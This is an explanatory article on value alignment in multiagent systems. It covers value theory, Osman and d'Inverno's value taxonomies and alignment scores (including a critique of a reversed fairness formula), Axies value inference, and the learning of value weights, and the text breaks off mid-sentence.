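# Value alignment in multiagent systems: ambiguous, conflicting and changing human values

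## Values, norms and groups of agents

Value alignment in multiagent systems is the problem of getting a group of interacting agents to behave in line with human values. In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person. A multiagent system is several agents whose actions affect one another. It may include people, as in a hospital ward where doctors work alongside scheduling software, or consist only of machines, as in a market where only programs trade.

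Norms govern most such groups. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action, often with a sanction for breaking it, such as a library's rule that borrowers return books within three weeks or pay a fine. Values are more abstract than norms. They are ideas of what is desirable, such as fairness, security and honesty, that people use to guide and judge behaviour in many situations. A value system is the set of values that a person or group holds, together with their relative importance. Two people can hold the same values but have different value systems, because one puts security first and the other puts freedom first.

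### What a value is

Psychologists have never quite settled the definition. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, collect ten competing ones, in which values turn up as conceptions, beliefs, principles and convictions. (Nardine Osman works at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, Mark d'Inverno at Goldsmiths in London.) The nearest thing to common ground is a list of five features that goes back to the psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*. On their account, values

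- are concepts or beliefs;
- concern desirable end states or ways of behaving;
- transcend specific situations;
- guide how people select or evaluate behaviour and events;
- stand in an order of relative importance.

In a more recent summary, Schwartz (2022) lists six features of values. He adds that values carry feeling when activated, and that the trade-off among competing values, rather than any single value, guides what people do.

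Shalom Schwartz also proposed a list of the values themselves, which researchers who build value-aligned software use widely. The ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. The circle has two axes: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz says a person can pursue two opposed values, but only through different acts at different times. On this theory, conflict is a normal part of having values, and thinking more clearly will not remove it.

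Preferences, goals and norms are easy to confuse with values. A preference ranks particular options, such as the early train over the late one, whereas a value is a standard that produces many such rankings and that other values support or oppose. A goal is something a person can reach and be done with. In contrast, the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whom Osman and d'Inverno quote, wrote that "the individual does not try to 'reach' the value of fairness" but is guided by it while pursuing other things. This distinction is not sharp, since Schwartz describes values as referring to desirable goals. A norm prescribes what to do in a specific kind of case. People tend to accept or resist a norm according to how well it fits their values, and one value can justify quite different norms in different places.

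### The uHelp communities

The uHelp app shows how much those norms can differ. A team at the Barcelona institute, including Osman, built it so that people could find everyday help within their social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Fairness came up as an important value in design meetings with prospective users, and Osman and d'Inverno describe two communities that understood it differently.

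The first was a group of single parents from Barcelona's Association of Monoparental Families. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take. They did not want greedy members who constantly ask for help and never offer any. In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) give a version of this that a computer can check, in which the number of times a member asks for help may not exceed 125 per cent of the number of times they have given it. For example, someone who has helped eight times may ask for help ten times.

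The second community consisted of volunteers who support older people. Under the parents' rule, members could ask for at most 125 per cent of the help they had given, so an 85-year-old man who had never volunteered could never ask for any. The community thought this was clearly wrong, because its older members were supposed to feel free to ask. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

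The two readings can lead to different judgements even when everybody both gives and takes. Suppose four members carry out eight tasks in a month. Two of them do three tasks each and ask for help three times, and the other two do one task each and ask once. The parents would call the month fair because everyone gave as much as they took, but the volunteers would not, because two people did three quarters of the work.

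### Learning to act, alone and in groups

Many of the agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that maximises the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, each step yields several rewards, one for each objective or value. Suppose a program assigns volunteers to requests, and one policy earns 8 for speed and 2 for even workload while another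 earns 5 and 6. Neither is better on both counts, but a designer can choose between them by weighting the two values. With equal weights the second policy wins by 5.5 to 5, and with 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for workload the first wins by 6.2 to 5.3, so whoever chooses the weights makes the value judgement.

With a group, the first question is whose values count. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists six sets of people whose values might: direct users, those who decide to deploy the system, those affected by its decisions, the majority of society, vulnerable groups, and policymakers. These people will often want different things. A group of agents can also produce effects that no single agent causes. If every member of uHelp had an assistant program that always asked the most reliable volunteer nearby, each request would be sensible, but one volunteer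 would end up doing half the work in the district. Inspecting any one assistant would not reveal the problem. The agents may also come from different makers, so no designer can read or change all their code, or assume that they weigh values in the same way. Tzeng and Dignum imagine agents from a strongly individualist culture working in a collectivist one. Each agent picks the option best for itself and relies on the mechanism to produce a good outcome for the group, and people in the collectivist society may find the result unacceptable.

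### Russell's demand and three obstacles

The slogan for much of this research comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short piece for the website Edge, he proposed changing the goal of artificial intelligence. Instead of pure intelligence, he wrote in a passage reproduced by FHI (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford), "we need to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He reasoned that when a system's behaviour affects many variables but its objective includes only some of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. The assistants that wear out a reliable volunteer are a small example, because their objective included speed but not her free time.

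Taken literally, "provably" means with a mathematical guarantee, which is much stronger than decent behaviour in tests. A guarantee needs a precise statement of what it guarantees, but Osman and d'Inverno (2023) describe human values as "notorious for being ambiguous, contradictory and ever-changing".

Values can remain ambiguous even when they are expressed as formulas. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists measure income inequality with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, the Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 per cent. A tax that moves money from fairly well-off households below the richest tenth to households just above the middle lowers the Gini index but leaves the Palma ratio unchanged. Whether the tax promotes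 equality therefore depends on which measure is used, and both are respectable.

Values conflict both between people and within one person. On a social media platform, freedom of expression conflicts with protection from harm, and one user laughs at a sarcastic meme that another finds offensive. Tzeng and Dignum also describe an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during negotiations. She still values honesty, but she has two commitments that call for different actions at the same time.

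The same authors use sustainability as an example of change. As awareness of the environment grows, a system that ranked sustainability low may have to move it up. Schwartz's theory allows for this change in importance, since its ten values and their circle stay fixed while people and groups differ in how they rank them. Osman and d'Inverno want the list of values, and their meanings, to be open as well. Part of their evidence comes from fieldwork. Doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona began with the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), and cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life emerged in discussion. Firefighters in Costa Rica held quite different values from firefighters in Catalonia. This is good evidence that values vary with the setting and that a fixed list misses some of them. It is weaker evidence of change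 over time, since it compares places or records what people came to mention during a conversation.

### The agenda

Osman and d'Inverno's 2023 paper divides the problem into four challenges:

1. How to identify the values in play. Someone who joins a community has to work out which values it runs on, and a designer has to ask the people the system will serve. The answer should include how the values relate to one another and how much each matters.
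2. How to move from individual to collective values. A group can compute a common value system from those of its members, or the members can argue and negotiate until they agree on one. Some may still find the result too far from their own values and leave, and others may have to stay and work under it.
3. How an agent decides what it values now and what it does next. It has its own value system and the group's to consider, and the two may recommend different actions.
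4. How to build a system that stays aligned, with evidence that holds up over a sustained period while the values of its users shift. Most existing work goes through the group's norms, including norm synthesis, a computer search for the rules that best promote given values.

The order matters because an error in one step carries into the next. If a designer wrongly assumes that the older people's community understands fairness as give and take, even a flawless method of combining values will combine the wrong thing, and the search for norms will find rules that keep the man of eighty-five from asking. Osman and d'Inverno complain that earlier systems mostly treated values as labels, using a word like "fairness" without defining it. They propose the value taxonomy, a graph that breaks each value down into conditions a machine can check. They do not expect ordinary users to draw these graphs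 or put a number on every part of them. Instead, the software should show people what it has learned about their values, for them to approve or correct.

The paper is only a few pages long and reports no experiments. Its authors call it a "blue sky paper", meaning a short position paper. It offers a definition and a sensible division of labour, so it can't show whether a given part of the work is feasible. Their much longer 2024 paper kept the four challenges but changed their names slightly, and the "ethical" multiagent system of the fourth became a "value-aligned" one.

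Osman later regrouped the agenda under the term value awareness. She defines a value-aware system as one that understands a human's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. The first two of the old challenges fall under understanding, and the last two under abiding. Explanation was lower on the list in 2023 but is now one of the three pillars, although Osman concedes that research on it remains underdeveloped. Her group is also working with the Hospital del Mar on a system that makes doctors more aware of their own values while leaving the decisions to them. It shows doctors which values a possible action promotes, and it uses a multi-objective Markov decision process to assess entire medical protocols.

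Sz-Ting Tzeng and Frank Dignum, of Umeå University in Sweden, start from the same difficulties and argue that AI systems should reason about values over the long term, that the field needs deeper theory about how values depend on one another, and that the problem is best framed in terms of multiagent systems. They support the last claim with examples, such as residents, developers and advocacy groups bargaining over a city's land-use plan, which do show that aligning one agent with one person is not enough. They accept Schwartz's theory as a starting point, but think that it may overstate how universal values are and that its ten values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They also doubt that every machine needs values, giving a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of one that doesn't.

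Tzeng and Dignum's first claim would change the 2023 agenda the most. They describe a man who normally cycles to work for the sake of the environment, drives one day because the weather is dreadful, and makes up for it by giving up a car trip at the weekend. The drive is a lapse when judged on its own, but over the month he has lived by his values about as well as anyone does. A system that scores each action separately would mark him down, and an assistant built on such scores might keep urging him to cycle in dreadful weather. But a system that allows for lapses needs some way to tell a temporary deviation from a permanent one, and Tzeng and Dignum admit that the boundary is unclear.

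## Turning a vague value into something a machine can check

A program can count how often each member of a community has asked for help and offered it, but it can't tell whether the community is fair. A value taxonomy connects fairness to these counts. It is a graph with "fairness" at the top, narrower readings of fairness below it, and conditions about requests, offers and tasks at the bottom.

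### The parts of a value taxonomy

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) defines a value taxonomy as a triple V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is a set of edges (arrows from one node to another), and I is a function that gives each node's importance as a number or marks it as undefined.

Some nodes are only names. These label nodes carry words such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The others are property nodes, and each of them states a condition that a program can check against the state of the world. For the uHelp communities, the taxonomy of fairness looks like this:

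- fairness
  - reciprocity
    - balanced give and take
      - p₁: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help
      - p₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the times she actually helped
  - fair treatment
    - balanced division of labour
      - p₃: tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers
    - fitting reward (no property yet)

The two conditions under "balanced give and take" differ because the app does not choose everyone who offers help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with only p₂. Some members keep offering help but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help, and the community adds p₁ to credit their offers.

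Osman and d'Inverno use a directed acyclic graph, in which edges run from general nodes to more specific ones and cannot form a loop. They use this instead of a tree because a node may have two parents. Equal treatment, for example, is a narrower reading of both social justice and equality.

Property nodes must be lowest nodes, mainly to keep things simple. It would be odd to treat a condition about requests and offers as a more general idea than reciprocity. One condition could sensibly sit above another that it covers, as "no volunteer does more than half the tasks" covers "no volunteer does more than a third". But then software would have to verify that the first condition covers the second, and a designer would have to decide whether the higher condition should count for more. A lowest node can also be a label, such as "fitting reward", that nobody has found a way to measure yet.

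A designer can attach properties to actions as well as outcomes, for instance to say that lying is never acceptable, provided that the logical language can express them. The framework does not prescribe a particular language or scale of importance. Schwartz's questionnaires used a scale from −1 (opposed to the value) to 7 (supreme importance), while Osman and d'Inverno use −1 to 1 in their examples, with 0 for indifference.

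People often find it easier to rank values than to assign them numerical weights. Three doctors at the Hospital del Mar, for example, agreed on justice first, then non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. Software can convert a ranking into weights, but many sets of weights fit the same ranking. Both 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 fit the doctors' ranking, but beneficence has a weight of 0.25 in the first set and 0.1 in the second.

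### Keeping the importances consistent

If a community cares little about every reading of fairness, it makes no sense for its taxonomy to give fairness itself a high importance. Osman and d'Inverno therefore require coherence, which means that the importance of every parent node is an aggregate of the importances of its children:

I(n) = A(I(c₁), …, I(cₘ)), where c₁, …, cₘ are the children of n.

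They place three demands on the aggregation function A:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if all the children have importance i, the parent has importance i.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Idempotence rules out adding (two children at 0.5 would give a parent at 1) and multiplying (they would give 0.25). Together with monotonicity, it also keeps the parent's importance between those of its least and most important children. If every child is raised to the level of the most important one, the parent can't fall, by monotonicity, and must equal that level, by idempotence. The parent therefore can't have started above that level. Lowering every child to the level of the least important one gives the lower bound in the same way.

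Functions that meet all three requirements are averaging operators, which include the mean, the median, the minimum and the maximum. The maximum makes a value as important as its most important reading, while the mean lowers that importance if other readings matter less. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of function open and use the mean in their examples.

A drawback of the mean is that it depends on how finely someone has drawn the graph. Suppose fairness has two children with importances 0.9 and 0.3, so its own importance is 0.6. If an engineer splits the more important child into two nodes at 0.9 each, the importance of fairness rises to 0.7, although nobody cares about it more than before.

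A bigger problem is that opposite judgements cancel out. Two children at +1 and −1 average to 0, which is also the number for a value that nobody cares about. This nearly happens in an example from *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper. In the community that supports older people, p₁ and p₂ have an importance of −0.5, because a demand for give and take was unwelcome there, and p₃ has an importance of 0.9. Reciprocity then comes out at −0.5. Equal treatment, that version's counterpart of fair treatment, has a second child, equal pay, with no property below it. The paper sets such nodes to zero, so equal treatment gets (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. The importance of fairness is therefore (−0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = −0.025, which represents the community as very slightly against fairness even though it insists on even workloads.

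The published version instead gives p₁ and p₂ an importance of 0 and removes their branch before showing the result, so fairness gets the full 0.9. Averaging over the whole graph before removing anything would have given 0.45. The 2023 version also mentions that importance could be a range or a probability distribution rather than a single number. That would help here, because it would distinguish a wide spread around zero from indifference.

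### Filling in the missing numbers

Few people will put a number on every node, so Osman and d'Inverno provide an algorithm to fill in the missing ones. It starts at the top of the graph, passes numbers up and down wherever coherence determines them, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, the single parents might give fairness 0.6, p₁ 0.8 and p₂ 0.2, and leave everything else blank.

1. Fairness has a number and both its children are blank. There are numbers further down the reciprocity branch, so the algorithm waits before dividing anything between them.
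2. Both children of "balanced give and take" have numbers, so it gets their mean, 0.5. It is the only child of reciprocity, so reciprocity gets 0.5 as well.
3. Fairness now has one blank child. Its two children must add up to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so fair treatment gets 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.
4. Both children of fair treatment are blank, with no numbers below them. They must add up to 1.4, and the algorithm splits this equally, so division of labour and fitting reward get 0.7 each. The condition p₃ then gets 0.7 from its only parent.

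Two more rules cover the remaining cases. If a parent and some of its children are blank, and nothing is known below those children, the algorithm gives the parent and the blank children the mean of the other children's numbers. If a parent and all its children have numbers but the numbers are inconsistent, the algorithm reports an error and stops.

The parents in this example never mentioned rewards, yet "fitting reward" ended up at 0.7. That number is a guess made by dividing equally, and people should be able to see that. The published paper's diagram shows specified numbers in black and deduced ones in grey.

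The algorithm can also assign numbers outside the scale. If the parents give fairness 0.9 but p₁ and p₂ only 0.2, reciprocity gets 0.2 and fair treatment gets 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, although the scale stops at 1. The algorithm checks for a mismatch only when all of a node's children already have numbers, so it accepts the 1.6 and passes it down. A designer would need to add a range check, and then ask the parents which of their numbers they want to change.

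### From importance to an alignment score

The alignment score says how far the behaviour of a person or group satisfies a taxonomy. In its general form, it combines the importance of each property node with the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, and leaves open how to combine them. The version that Osman and d'Inverno use in practice is

score = [I(p₁) · s(p₁) + … + I(pₖ) · s(pₖ)] / k,

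where k is the number of property nodes and s(p) is the degree of satisfaction of p. Finding s(p) takes a model of how the person or group behaves, and the paper assumes that one is available.

In the worked example, a mutual aid community has strict norms that spread tasks evenly, so s(p₃) = 0.9. Its incentives for volunteering work only moderately well, so s(p₁) = 0.5. The importances are 1 for p₁ and 0.5 for p₃, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

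It isn't obvious whether 0.475 is good, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than the sum of their importances. A few variations on the example show the difference this makes.

| Case | Divide by number of properties | Divide by sum of importances |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 0.475 | 0.633 |
| Perfect behaviour on both properties | 0.75 | 1 |
| Example plus a fully satisfied property of importance 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.656 |
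| Example with p₂ kept at importance 0 | 0.317 | 0.633 |
| s(p₁) = 0.9 and s(p₃) = 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.633 |

With the published formula, a community that does everything right scores only 0.75. Taking on a further minor commitment and honouring it completely can lower a community's score from 0.475 to 0.35. In general, a new property raises the score only if its importance times its satisfaction is higher than the score so far. Even a property the community doesn't care about can lower the score. The condition p₂ has importance 0 in this context, but leaving it in cuts the score by a third. The paper describes removing such nodes as an optional step for tidier diagrams.

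None of this matters when a designer compares two sets of norms for one community with one taxonomy, because both scores have the same divisor and their ranking doesn't change. Problems arise when someone compares two communities, sets a pass mark, or follows a single community over the years while its taxonomy grows. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of the importances would fix most of these problems.

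It would not help with the last row of the table, where give and take works almost perfectly and the division of labour is very poor, but the score is the same as in the original example. Any weighted average lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. A community that regards even workloads as a minimum, not as something to trade off, needs to combine the properties differently, for example by taking the lowest score. The general form of the score allows for this.

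The scale of satisfaction is also inconsistent. The formula assumes that s(p) lies between 0 and 1, but the paper's own formulas for p₁ and p₃ range from −1 to 1. This matters for properties with negative importance, because the scale determines whether people get credit for avoiding them. Suppose a community gives a property an importance of −0.5 and its members avoid it completely. This adds nothing to their total on a scale from 0 to 1, but adds (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

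### An error in the fairness formula

Osman and d'Inverno explain reciprocity as not asking for more help than one volunteers. Their definition of a property node uses the same idea as its example, with offers of help outnumbering requests. The formula for p₁, however, is

requests / offers > 1,

which is true of someone who asks more often than she offers. The degree of satisfaction goes the same way. If R is the ratio of requests to offers and R_max is the largest ratio that the designer allows for, then

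s(p₁) = (R − 1) / (R_max − 1) if R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise.

If R_max = 5, a member who asks for help ten times and offers it twice has R = 5 and gets 1, the top mark for reciprocity. A member who offers ten times and asks twice has R = 0.2 and gets −0.8. The single parents wanted to keep greedy members in check, but this formula gives those members the highest scores. The surrounding text also states that satisfaction rises as the ratio grows, so the problem is more than a misprinted symbol.

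The worked example has the same reversal. With R_max = 5, the value s(p₁) = 0.5 means that R is three requests per offer. If the community's incentives to volunteer succeed, offers go up, R goes down, and the community's alignment score goes down too.

The same reversal appears in the 2023 version, in the 2024 paper at AAMAS, the main conference on multiagent systems, and in the revised version that Osman and d'Inverno posted in February 2026. They did correct a different sign error in the conference paper. The 2023 formula for p₃ lacked a minus sign, so the most uneven division of labour possible scored 1, the same as a perfectly even one.

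Reversing the inequality would fix the sign but not the whole formula. The highest score would then go to a member who gives constantly and never asks (R = 0), which few people would call balanced. A formula for balance would peak at R = 1 and fall off on both sides. The parents complained about greed, so they may have wanted only a cap on requests. That isn't clear from the label "balanced give and take", and only the parents can settle it. The ratio also divides by zero for a member who has never offered anything.

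The example applies p₁ to a whole community, which leaves another gap. If two members each make five requests and five offers, the total ratio is 1, but it is also 1 if one member makes all ten requests and the other makes all ten offers. The total doesn't show the imbalance p₁ is supposed to catch, so a designer has to specify how to combine the members' separate results.

The examples are deliberately simple, and a designer could correct these errors in an afternoon, so they are only a weak argument against value taxonomies. They do show that writing a property as a formula does not make it correct. A proof that a system satisfies p₁ as published would be valid, but it would not show that the system respects the value p₁ was meant to express. Osman and d'Inverno have the people concerned agree on the labels and engineers write the properties. The errors here are in the properties, while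 the people most likely to object to them are looking at the labels. One easy safeguard is to test each property on a few invented members whom the community has already judged, starting with a greedy one.

### Measuring an even workload

The condition p₃ has the right sign but does not specify how to measure difference. It requires difference(D, U) < ε, where D is the actual division of tasks over the volunteers, U is a perfectly even one, and ε is a tolerance. Osman and d'Inverno suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the earth mover's distance, and leave the choice to whoever builds the system. The choice of measure also mattered for income inequality, where a tax could lower the Gini index and leave the Palma ratio unchanged.

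If dᵢ is volunteer i's share of the tasks and n is the number of volunteers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of D from U is the sum of dᵢ · ln(n · dᵢ) over all volunteers. The same formula applied to shares of income is the Theil index. The earth mover's distance measures how much one would have to move to turn D into U. If all volunteers count as equally far apart, this distance is the share of tasks that would have to be reassigned.

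Suppose four volunteers share twelve tasks a month. In March they do 6, 3, 3 and 0, and in April 5, 5, 1 and 1.

| Measure | March | April | More even month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 0.25 | 0.33 | March |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (Theil index) | 0.35 | 0.24 | April |
| Gini index | 0.38 | 0.33 | April |

With a tolerance of 0.3, March passes and April fails under the earth mover's distance. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence reverses both results. The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Measured from U to D instead, it is infinite for March because one volunteer did nothing.

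The earth mover's distance counts only the tasks above an even share, so it is the same whether one person or two do the extra work. The divergence is higher when a single volunteer does half of all the work. Both are reasonable readings of "balanced division of labour", and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them. It would be more useful to show the volunteers the two months and ask which was fairer.

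### Other ways to represent a value

According to Osman and d'Inverno, earlier systems defined values through labels or goals instead of taxonomies. They believe theirs is the first formal representation of values to include meaning, importance and the relations between values.

A bare label is easy to write down, it has no signs to get wrong, and everybody can argue about it. But the single parents and the older people's volunteers would both enter "fairness", and software that compared their values would report full agreement even if they meant different things by it. Someone also has to tell the system by hand which actions or norms promote the label, so the real definition of fairness is whatever that person has in mind.

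Another approach represents a value as a preference over states of the world. For fairness, for example, a month in which four volunteers do three tasks each is better than one in which a single volunteer does all twelve. People can make such comparisons without formulas, and nobody who compared a greedy member with a generous one would have made the mistake in p₁. The difficulty is the number of comparisons, since there are 455 ways to divide twelve tasks among four volunteers, which makes 103,285 pairs. Many answers could be inferred from others if the preferences are consistent, but a real community has far more than twelve tasks and one value. A list of preferences also leaves out the reasons for them, so if two communities rank a month differently, the list doesn't show that one was thinking of give and take and the other of workload.

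An alignment score also produces such a ranking, because it gives every state a number. A taxonomy is therefore a compressed set of preferences with an explanation attached, and errors like the one in p₁ arise in the compression. Collecting a few dozen comparisons from people and checking the formulas against them would combine the strengths of taxonomies and preferences.

The position paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preference orderings and utility functions are too simple to distinguish lasting values from passing wishes, and that free text has too little structure to reason with. It calls for "thick models of value", which would represent values and norms with enough structure for a system to distinguish them from other wishes, take account of the social setting of a choice, and apply them in new areas.

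The moral graph in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives some idea of what this could look like. Participants describe the values that matter to them in particular scenarios, and the system merges duplicates and writes each value up as a "values card". The cards alone don't settle which value should take priority when two conflict, so participants also compare values. Each comparison adds an edge to the graph, recording that a user thinks one value is wiser than another in a given context. A simple vote for the most popular value would not record that context.

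Taxonomies and moral graphs are both directed graphs, but their edges mean different things. In a taxonomy, an edge leads from a general value to a narrower interpretation of it. In a moral graph, an edge records which of two values a person finds wiser in a given context. Participants from uHelp could say that reciprocity is wiser among parents of similar means, and that an even workload is wiser when the members are old and frail. A moral graph doesn't need importance numbers, so opposing judgments don't average out to zero, and it records who made each judgment.

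The drawback of a values card is that it describes a value in words, not as a condition a machine can check. To find out whether last month's division of tasks lived up to a card, a person or a language model has to read it and judge, and two judges may disagree. This is a serious problem for a group of agents that act thousands of times a day, and a proof about the group's behaviour would have nothing precise to refer to. Moral graphs look better suited to finding out what people care about and which value takes priority, and property nodes to monitoring behaviour afterwards. A designer could combine them by putting property nodes under a values card.

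### What measurement leaves out

The most common objection to this approach is that a measurable property captures only part of a value. Counting tasks treats an hour of driving in the rain and five minutes on the phone as the same contribution. Counting requests ignores why someone asked, so a mother who needed help every day for a month because her child was in hospital looks the same as one who couldn't be bothered to do things herself. Members who know what is counted can also raise their count without contributing more. Under p₁ (with its sign corrected), for example, a member could build up credit by offering help at four in the morning, when nobody will take it.

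Osman and d'Inverno don't claim that a taxonomy captures a value completely. They accept that some concepts may stay abstract for a while, and they expect communities to add nodes as they gain experience. They also consider a related doubt, which is that a machine only needs the property nodes, so the labels above them are decoration. Their answer is that the labels are there for people. When the older people's volunteers rejected the parents' rule, they could go back up to "fairness" and come down by a different branch, which they couldn't have done with a bare list of conditions. The step from p₂ to p₁ was a revision of the same kind. (How a taxonomy should vary between contexts and over time is a problem of its own.)

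This is a good reply, because a formula that people can inspect and change is better than a number from a system that nobody can open. But the formula only helps if somebody inspects it, and the reversed formula for p₁ has been in print since 2023, in a paper written by experts for other experts. Volunteers with a shift to cover will not spot such an error any better than the experts by reading inequalities, but they would notice if the app let a greedy member ask for an eleventh favour and turned down a generous one.

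Revision also works better for wrong properties than for missing ones, because a wrong property produces odd results that people can complain about, while a missing one produces none. Fitting reward has no property node, so it adds nothing to the alignment score, however important the community says it is. A program that searches for the highest-scoring norms could therefore give the same two people the worst jobs every week, as long as everyone had the same number of jobs. A designer can at least print, next to every score, the labels it does not cover.

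## Finding out which values people hold

Filling in a value taxonomy requires finding out which values belong in it, what they mean to the people concerned, and how much each person cares about them. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) point out that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. They prefer to start from people's actions and the reasons people give for them.

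Value inference is the process of finding out, in steps, which values people hold. Identification finds the values that matter in a particular context, and estimation works out how each person ranks them. Aggregation then combines the individual value systems into one for the group.

Leaving a value out at the start can distort the later steps. Suppose the list for a uHelp community doesn't include privacy, and one member keeps turning down help because she doesn't want strangers in her home. The software can't record that she values privacy, so it has to explain her refusals using the listed values and may infer that she cares little about community. Liscio and colleagues describe the effects of identification on the later steps as largely unexplored.

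### Fixed lists and lists drawn from the context

The easiest way to get a list of values is to use an existing one, such as Schwartz's ten values. Researchers can also use a fixed list to compare people in different countries. But experts drew up these lists without asking the people a particular system will serve, and many of the values are irrelevant to a given decision. People also rank values differently depending on the context. Someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

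Meanings shift as well. Privacy can mean being left alone, or it can mean control over who collects and passes on information about you. On social media the second meaning is the relevant one. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, therefore propose building a new list for each context, out of what people have written about it. (The name is Greek for "values".)

Axies needs a large collection of opinions. The researchers used opinions from two Dutch consultations, one on relaxing Covid-19 measures (59,461 opinions) and one on sustainable energy (3,221). Participants chose between policy options and could add their reasons. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

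A small group of annotators, who need not be design experts, turns these opinions into a list in two phases.

In the first phase, each annotator works alone, reading one opinion at a time and considering which value lies behind it. The annotator then adds a value with a name and some keywords or revises an earlier one. Nobody can read all 59,461 opinions, so a program chooses the order. It uses a language model to convert every opinion and value into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each unread opinion, it then measures the distance to the nearest opinion anyone in the group has seen or the nearest value this annotator has written down, whichever is closer. The opinion with the largest distance comes next, so unusual concerns appear before repeated ones, such as a tenth complaint about loneliness. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer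 change their lists.

In the second phase, the annotators merge their lists. The program shows them the two most similar values, and they decide whether to merge, reword or keep them. It then shows the next pair. At the end, the annotators write a defining goal for each value. One of the Covid-19 lists contained "mental health", with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress. Another value was "economic prosperity", with the goal "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

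To test the method, two groups of three annotators each produced one list of values for each of the two topics. Two policy experts judged whether the four lists fitted their contexts, and 52 crowd workers judged how clear the values were and how well the two groups' lists matched. Liscio and colleagues report that the lists were specific to their context, comprehensible, and consistent between groups. In an extended study with 72 crowd workers, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) compared the lists with Schwartz's values and found the lists more specific and better suited to labelling opinions.

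The greater specificity is unsurprising, since one list was made from opinions about energy policy and the other was meant for all of life. The consistency between the groups of annotators matters more, because it suggests that the lists reflect the Dutch public and not the annotators. But two groups of three people are limited evidence for that conclusion. The public's role was also passive, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledged two years later. The participants wrote opinions, and other people decided which values these expressed.

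Axies also leaves the problem of defining what values mean largely unsolved. "Being able to pay and afford what you need" is clearer than "economic prosperity", but a machine still can't check whether it holds. In Osman and d'Inverno's terms, the phrase is a label node that still needs its property nodes.

### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume that a method such as Axies has already produced the labels, and divide the rest into two learning problems. One is to learn the grounding, which is the concrete, measurable meaning of each value. The other is to learn how much weight each agent gives each value.

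For every value v there is an alignment function A_v, which gives each option a number. An agent's value system is a ranking of the options, and a weighted sum represents it:

total = w₁ · A₁(option) + … + wₘ · Aₘ(option).

In their running example, a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability has two routes to choose from.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
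|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares more about efficiency than fuel, but she takes the motorway because the city centre's advantage in efficiency is too small to make up for the extra fuel. The weights also depend on the units. If the efficiency figures are in hours and someone converts them to minutes, the same weights give −218 for the city centre and −253.2 for the motorway, so she would choose the city centre instead. A weight of 2 can therefore be interpreted only together with its grounding.

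For a series of decisions, the options are trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so each value becomes one of the rewards in a multi-objective Markov decision process. The method also assumes that all the agents share one grounding, that no agent gives a value a negative weight, and that agents use considerations other than their values only to break ties.

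#### Learning the meaning

Observed choices are a poor guide to what a value means. If an agent always picks action a over b and c, any grounding that puts a first will fit, and it may have b and c in the wrong order. The method therefore uses comparisons made separately for each value. For a pair of trajectories τ and τ′, an expert states how much better one of them does on, say, sustainability. The answer is a number between 0 and 1:

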